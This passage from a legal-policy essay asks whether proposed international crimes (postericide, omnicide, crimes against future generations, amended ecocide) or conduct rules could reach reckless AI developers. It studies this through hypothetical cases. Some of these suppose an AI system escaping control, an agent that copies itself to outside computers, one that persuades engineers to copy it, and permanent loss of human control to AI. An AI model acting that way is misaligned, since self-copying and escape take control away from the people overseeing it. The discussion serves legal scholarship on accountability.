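Environmental lawyers have met the same obstacle. Bertram records, in a policy brief, a "flurry" of submissions to the ICC's prosecutor alleging that environmental damage amounted to extermination, persecution or other inhumane acts. In *200 Words to Save the Planet*, Kate Mackintosh (2021), a lawyer who sat on the Panel, discussed the people poisoned by toxic metals in Cerro de Pasco, Peru. She thought a court could treat this as a crime against humanity only if it could be described as an attack on the population.

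David Crane, the founding chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, has a newer idea that comes closer to covering the infrastructure failure. He told Shinge, in *'When a state decides it can't win, it begins to punish civilians'*, that prosecutors could charge "Mass Destruction", the wrecking of civilian infrastructure for no military reason, as another inhumane act. His former court accepted forced marriage as a new crime in this way. But Crane has in mind a state or rebel force trying to subdue a population, whereas faulty AI agents that shut down a payment system do similar damage without anyone intending to punish civilians.

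The other two core crimes are no more useful here, because war crimes need an armed conflict and aggression needs a state leader.

### Postericide

McKinnon's full definition of postericide is "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Because recklessness is enough, the crime could apply to a developer who did not want anyone to die.

She judges near extinction by whether an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process that can quickly deplete the world's population or kill everyone in a short time, and not simply by how many people are alive. Roughly 100,000 years ago there may have been only 2,000 to 5,000 humans, and one disease could have killed them all. But a population that small might be quite safe if a benign AI system reliably managed human reproduction, while eight billion people would be near extinction if a particle accelerator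 were going to destroy the Earth tomorrow. Postericide is conduct that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

In one of McKinnon's invented examples, a fossil fuel company spends decades developing a way to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and desperate governments pay it to start. Fifty years later a financial crash destroys the company and the spraying stops. Greenhouse gases have kept accumulating, so temperatures rise quickly to seven degrees or more above their old level. Nobody wanted this, and McKinnon deliberately leaves open who was at fault. The example suits AI fairly well, because the danger comes from an ordinary business whose product the world can't safely do without.

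None of the three test cases clearly qualifies. The pathogen kills fewer than one person in 25,000 worldwide and then, presumably, stops spreading. A prosecutor could still charge the developer if the same model could have helped someone make a virus that threatened the whole species, since postericide doesn't depend on what actually happened. The escaped system would count only if it could drive humanity towards extinction, and the infrastructure failure wouldn't count at all.

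McKinnon's comparison with drunk driving would help a prosecutor less than it seems to. "Driving with more than 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood" describes conduct without mentioning danger, so a police officer can check it at the roadside. Postericide forbids "conduct which creates a new, or exacerbates an existing, extinction mechanism", and a court can't tell whether a model release fits that description without deciding whether it was dangerous. So the prosecutor would still have to use forecasts and near misses to prove that the release was dangerous.

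### Why near extinction would be a crime

McKinnon finds the usual explanations of why extinction is bad a poor basis for criminal law. Derek Parfit thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, partly because of the experience and knowledge that would never come about. Samuel Scheffler argued that our own projects would lose much of their point if we knew that humanity would end soon after our deaths. McKinnon accepts that some of this may be true, but doubts that international criminal law exists to protect the progress of knowledge or the conditions for finding life meaningful.

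She relies instead on "human security", which in its fuller versions covers food, health, income and political order as well as physical safety. Being safe today is worth little to someone who will be in danger for most of her future, so security depends on its "trajectory" as well as its present level. An extinction mechanism destroys both, so the crime has living victims, like the ICC's other crimes.

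McKinnon notes that a tyrannical world government could damage human security on the same scale as near extinction. Permanent loss of control to an AI system might do so too, even if everyone were fed and nobody killed. Her reason for creating the crime covers that outcome, but her definition does not, because it requires a danger of near extinction. A drafter who accepted her reason could add "or the permanent loss of human self-government" to the definition, but judges would then face the difficulties of deciding when control was lost.

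McKinnon also excludes ordinary people. She thinks the emissions from people's daily lives are not wrongful, though they contribute to climate change, and that the crime concerns people with unusual influence, who act mostly through companies or states. An office manager who replaces half her staff with AI would therefore not be guilty of it.

### Must the victims belong to a group?

The philosopher Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity would rule out postericide. May thinks international law may override a state's sovereignty only if the state has failed to protect its people's basic security and they are harmed because of what he calls "non-individualised characteristics", such as their religion or ethnicity. For May, such an attack denies the victims' individuality and so harms humanity as a whole. A virus that spreads from an AI-assisted laboratory would not meet the second condition,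 because it kills whoever breathes it in, whatever their religion, ethnicity or sex.

McKinnon replies that this is the weakest part of May's theory. Nobody would choose to have their basic rights violated, so any attack puts people in a group they would not have chosen, the group of its victims. Being targeted for one's ethnicity therefore can't be what makes an attack deny individuality. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's account, which drops the idea of harm to humanity. On their view, international law may intervene when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights, whoever the victims are.

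I think her reply succeeds, partly because the Rome Statute already requires discrimination only for persecution. Someone who has civilians shot at random can commit the crime against humanity of murder, and May himself allows that Hiroshima may be an exception to his rule. But dropping the group requirement leaves the crime defined almost entirely by its scale, and a bank collapse can also be large in scale. Postericide avoids that problem only because its threshold is so extreme.

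McKinnon acknowledges that she leaves some questions open, including excuses, punishment and how a group can be guilty. She also doesn't settle how to count the dangers. If five companies each make the same extinction mechanism slightly worse, a court would have to decide whether there are five crimes or one, and whether any of the companies contributed enough to be guilty.

### Omnicide

Omnicide is the intentional destruction of humanity. Supporters of making it a crime say that it is not a special case of genocide or crimes against humanity. They say a new crime is urgently needed because new technologies could soon allow small groups to destroy humanity on their own.

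A crime against humanity's future would differ from genocide. Suppose a cult of forty people tries to spread a virus that will kill everyone. Its members intend to kill every Dane, but not because the victims are Danes, so they are probably not guilty of genocide, which requires intent to destroy a group "as such". If the cult is an organisation with a policy of killing civilians, it commits crimes against humanity. A lone biologist with the same plan may not, since he is not part of an organisation. He would be guilty of murder under the law of almost any country, so the new crime would mainly add a name for the wrong and perhaps a duty on states to cooperate in catching him.

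Whether destroying humanity's future deserves its own name as a crime depends on a dispute in ethics. Torres (2025) describes three positions on human extinction. On "equivalence" views, how bad extinction is depends only on how it comes about, so killing everyone amounts to about eight billion murders. "Further-loss" views add the loss of everything that would have followed, which makes omnicide different in kind from mass murder. The third position holds that extinction would be better than survival. A treaty that copied the Genocide Convention's ban on direct and public incitement would have to avoid criminalizing the work of philosophers who defend this position.

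The definition of omnicide also has a gap. A cult leader who planned to kill everyone except 500 followers in a bunker could say that he never meant to destroy humanity. The definition of genocide avoids this problem by including intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part". But every murderer intends to destroy part of humanity, so omnicide would need a number or fraction instead.

For AI, the bigger limit is that omnicide requires intent. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use "omnicidal" more loosely, for any event that kills all or almost all humans, whether or not anybody intended it. A crime limited to intentional acts would cover someone who uses an AI model to kill everyone, but not the developer who supplied the model or a company whose system did the killing by itself. A version that covered recklessness could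 fill that gap, as manslaughter does alongside murder, but it would be very close to postericide.

### Crimes against future generations

According to Dangor's *Amending the Rome Statute and Peoples*, the World Future Council, a foundation based in Germany, commissioned this proposal from Sébastien Jodoin, a legal scholar then at a research centre on sustainable development law. Jodoin and the judges and lawyers he consulted settled the text by 2010. The proposal looks more like an ICC crime than postericide does, because it has an opening clause and a list of acts.

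The opening clause requires knowledge of a substantial likelihood that the act will have severe consequences for "the long-term health, safety, or means of survival of any identifiable group". The list has ten entries:

- forced labour and other dangerous living or working conditions
- unlawful seizure of a group's resources, including large-scale embezzlement
- deliberate deprivation of food, water or other things people need to survive
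- widespread or systematic forced eviction
- measures that seriously endanger health, such as blocking medical care or withholding essential information about an illness
- suppression of a group's culture, language or religion
- denial of education
- widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature
- unlawful pollution by substances or organisms that seriously endanger a group
- similar acts that intentionally and gravely imperil a group

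In some ways this crime suits AI better than ecocide does. The text applies to "any sphere of human activity", including science and business, and the crime is complete before the long-term consequences occur. Jodoin took "substantial likelihood" from the Blaškić judgment and concluded that the accused need not know that the act would be the only cause of the harm, or even an indispensable one. This would help in a case like the pathogen, where a developer and a murderous group both contribute.

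The AI cases do not fit the list. In the pathogen case, the group released an organism, but the developer released software. If the developer had also hidden test results that doctors needed, the words about withholding information might apply, though the text refers to "imposing measures" that endanger a group's health. The residual entry requires intent, but the agents in the infrastructure failure deprived people of power and money by mistake, and three weeks is hardly long-term. The escaped system has not yet done anything that resembles an entry on the list.

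The "identifiable group" requirement is a further but smaller obstacle. Jodoin's definition includes groups defined by geography, so the residents of a poisoned valley count. A prosecutor in the pathogen case could name the inhabitants of 20 countries, but nobody targeted them, and they have nothing in common except having caught the virus. The requirement makes sense for the harms Jodoin had in mind, in which somebody takes a people's water or land. Future generations are covered only indirectly, since nine of the ten acts require victims who are alive today. The tenth, damage to nature, does not, but an AI release rarely causes it.

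A list can also expand to cover unrelated wrongs. Dangor wanted to add illicit financial flows and more explicit wording on corruption, since he thinks economic systems that cause mass poverty kill more people than most genocides. If AI were added too, the crime would cover so many kinds of wrong that people would learn very little from its name.

### The six texts side by side

The table compares the three proposals with the three illustrative amendments to ecocide and shows whether each text could apply to the developer. Illustration A covers harm to people and essential systems as well as nature, Illustration B adds minimum figures, and Illustration C covers only harm that AI causes by damaging nature. For the illustrations, the table considers only the harm thresholds, so a prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge and an unlawful or wanton act.

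| Text | Pathogen | Escaped system, idle | Infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration A | Yes | If serious harm is likely | Yes |
| Illustration B | Yes | If likely harm exceeds a floor, or is severe harm to nature | No |
| Illustration C | Probably not | If severe harm to nature is likely | Only if pollution follows |
| Postericide | Only if the model endangered the species | Only if it could lead to near extinction | No |
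| Omnicide | No | No | No |
| Crimes against future generations | Probably not | No | No |

None of the separate crimes does better than Illustration A, which is surprising given that they were meant to protect humanity's future. They do avoid Illustration A's worst fault. Reckless bankers, the managers of a failed vaccine programme and a health minister who hesitated could not be charged with postericide, because none of them endangered the species.

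### New crime, wider ecocide or rules on conduct

National law can deal with a reckless company if the state wants it to. The best argument for a separate crime is that the state may itself order the reckless release, or pass a law that permits it. Jodoin recalls that the Allies faced this problem in 1945, when existing law did not clearly cover what German forces had done to Germany's own citizens. They created crimes against humanity to fill the gap. If a government gave an AI system control of its nuclear weapons over its own engineers' objections, every step might be lawful at home, but an international crime could still apply to the officials who gave the orders.

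McKinnon also draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of criminal trials, in which a trial calls people to answer to a community for a wrong that concerns all its members. She takes the relevant community here to be humanity, including people not yet born. No other community has an equal claim to call someone to account for risking the whole species. A crime with its own name would make this clearer than a sub-paragraph of ecocide.

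States can also create a new crime quickly. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* traces the word "genocide" to Raphäel Lemkin's book of 1944. The General Assembly recognised the crime two years later, and states adopted a convention in 1948. But they were responding to the Holocaust, whereas a crime of endangering humanity is meant to be in place before a catastrophe. Ecocide, which did not follow a comparable event, took from 1970 to 2024 to reach the ICC's members as a formal proposal.

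That history is also the best reason to amend ecocide instead. Vanuatu and its allies already have a text, draft Elements and a growing list of supporters. When Dangor wrote in 2021, no state had submitted any of the academics' draft crimes to the Court. States have since submitted ecocide, but postericide and crimes against future generations appear to have no government behind them. Mackintosh sees it as an advantage that the Panel built ecocide from existing law and concepts. Ecocide also has a workable threshold well below near extinction, so Illustration A would cover the pathogen case without anyone having to imagine human extinction. The argument is good on timing, but its substance is weak because Illustration A also covers the bankers.

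Drafters could also drop harm thresholds and prohibit dangerous conduct directly, as the 1970 Hague Convention does for hijacking. Seizing a plane with four passengers is the same offence as seizing a jumbo jet, so nobody has to estimate how many people the hijacker might have killed. A country that finds him must either extradite him or submit his case to its prosecutors.

For AI, a law could make it a crime to release a model that has failed a mandatory test of whether it helps people make pathogens, unless a regulator has cleared it. The prosecutor would need the test result, the release date and proof that no regulator had cleared the model. For the escaped system, the offence could be running an agent that can copy itself to outside computers when there is no tested way to stop it. For the infrastructure failure, it could be operating a payment system with no manual fallback, in which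 case the guilty person might be a director of the bank rather than the AI developer. National law can also punish the company, which the ICC cannot.

Rules like these cover all three cases, which none of the six texts does. They also don't apply to bankers or health ministers. But they cover only the dangers their drafters anticipated. A rule written only for self-copying agents would not cover a system that persuades engineers to copy it. A government can also repeal its rules or exempt its own army. On balance, rules on conduct seem better against companies, and a separate crime seems better against officials whose own state has authorised the danger. Cases of the second kind are rarer, but no national regulator can handle them.

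### If there is nobody left to hold the trial

A court could try postericide before any extinction happened, because the crime, like ecocide, is complete once someone creates the danger. The objection that extinction would leave no judges is therefore weak. Some extinction mechanisms would also take decades, which would leave time for a trial.

Deterrence is a harder problem. Suppose an executive thinks that releasing a model carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. A law that punished only extinction could never punish her, but she could be tried under an endangerment law if humanity survived. If she then had a one in five chance of being convicted and sentenced to 15 years, her expected prison time would be 2.7 years. That isn't trivial, but it may not deter someone willing to risk her own death and everyone else's to release the model. Judges might also be reluctant to convict,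 because every case they tried would involve a catastrophe that hadn't happened.

Someone who wants everyone dead, himself included, would care even less about prison. A law against omnicide would work mainly by letting police arrest him while he was still buying equipment. Most countries can already do that under their laws on murder and terrorism.

A regulator or civil court can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model even a day before the planned release, while a criminal trial at the ICC would take years.

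### Could the ICC cope?

McKinnon (2017) concedes that there may be good reasons not to push for postericide if it would make international criminal law more fragile. The Court is weaker now than it was then. Gaynor (2026), in *States parties to the ICC*, called this year's meeting of the Court's members a week of communicating justice "in times of crisis".

In the 1998 Rome negotiations, most states refused to give the Court jurisdiction over terrorism and drug trafficking, partly because they feared overloading it with less important cases and partly because they already cooperated well against those crimes. Jodoin answers that crimes against future generations are different because existing remedies are clearly inadequate. The same is true of reckless AI development, at least for now. Such cases are also unlikely to overload the Court, since prosecutors might bring only one in ten years.

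Jurisdiction is a more serious problem. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are not members of the Court, so the Court could usually prosecute only employees from member states or conduct on a member's territory. In 2018 its judges held that it could consider the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, because the crime was completed in Bangladesh, a member. A prosecutor might try to apply that reasoning if an American model caused deaths in member states. But in an endangerment offence the deaths are not part of the crime, so if an executive releases the model from San Francisco, the whole crime may have happened in the United States. The prosecutor could argue that an online release takes place wherever people download the model, but no court has decided whether it does.

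Oddly, a British engineer in that San Francisco office could be tried in The Hague while the American colleague who gave the order could not. Google DeepMind's staff in London would be more exposed to prosecution than their rivals in California. If the prosecutor charged an American chief executive, the US government would probably impose more sanctions, as it has over other cases. The UN Security Council can refer events in non-member states to the Court, but the US and China could each veto a referral.

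This is a strong argument against adding the crime to the Rome Statute soon, but a weaker one against creating the crime at all, because a treaty can create an international crime without setting up a court. The Genocide Convention was adopted in 1948, but no international tribunal convicted anyone of genocide until 1998.

### The planned convention on crimes against humanity

States are now negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity, which have never had their own convention. Genocide has had one since 1948. Human Rights Watch expects a conference to meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029, when it could adopt the treaty (*Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment*, 2025). According to *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026), the treaty would have no court of its own. Its members would have to make the listed acts crimes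 under their own law, then prosecute suspects or extradite them.

The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* page lists the governments that have suggested changes. The official deadline was 30 April 2026. Human Rights Watch notes that states may still propose changes, but these won't appear in the compiled text, which a preparatory committee will discuss in April 2027. Raman counted 64 submissions and found that nearly every amendment to the definition adds a new act, such as forced marriage, the slave trade or starvation. None of the additions Raman describes concerns AI.

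An AI offence would probably face the same objections that environmental crime faced in the 1990s. Just Security's *Attacks on Nature, Atrocities Against People* recounts that critics called the proposed crime imprecise and not serious enough. They also thought environmental law was too undeveloped to support it and that governments lacked the will. The International Law Commission split nine to nine on whether to include environmental damage among crimes against humanity.

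*Environmental Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), from the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), would make "widespread, long-lasting, or severe destruction of the environment" a crime against humanity when someone uses it as a means of harming civilians. The "or", borrowed from ENMOD, means that any one of the three is enough. This low threshold is workable because a prosecutor also has to prove a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. An AI offence could have a similarly low threshold if it defined the forbidden conduct as narrowly.

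But the opening clause that makes this possible also rules out a reckless developer. If states added "releasing a dangerous AI system" to the list, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the release was part of an attack. So the new entry would not cover the developer in the pathogen case, though it might cover a government that turned an AI system on its own people, which is probably a crime against humanity already.

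The institutional proposals may be more useful as a model for AI. The five Nordic countries want a committee of 18 independent experts. Governments would report to it every four years, and it could open confidential inquiries. Raman doubts that this will survive the negotiations, because a new crime requires nothing of a government on the day it signs, while a committee can ask awkward questions. A separate treaty on dangerous AI would need such a committee more than a longer list of crimes, since someone would have to find out that a system had escaped before any prosecutor could act.
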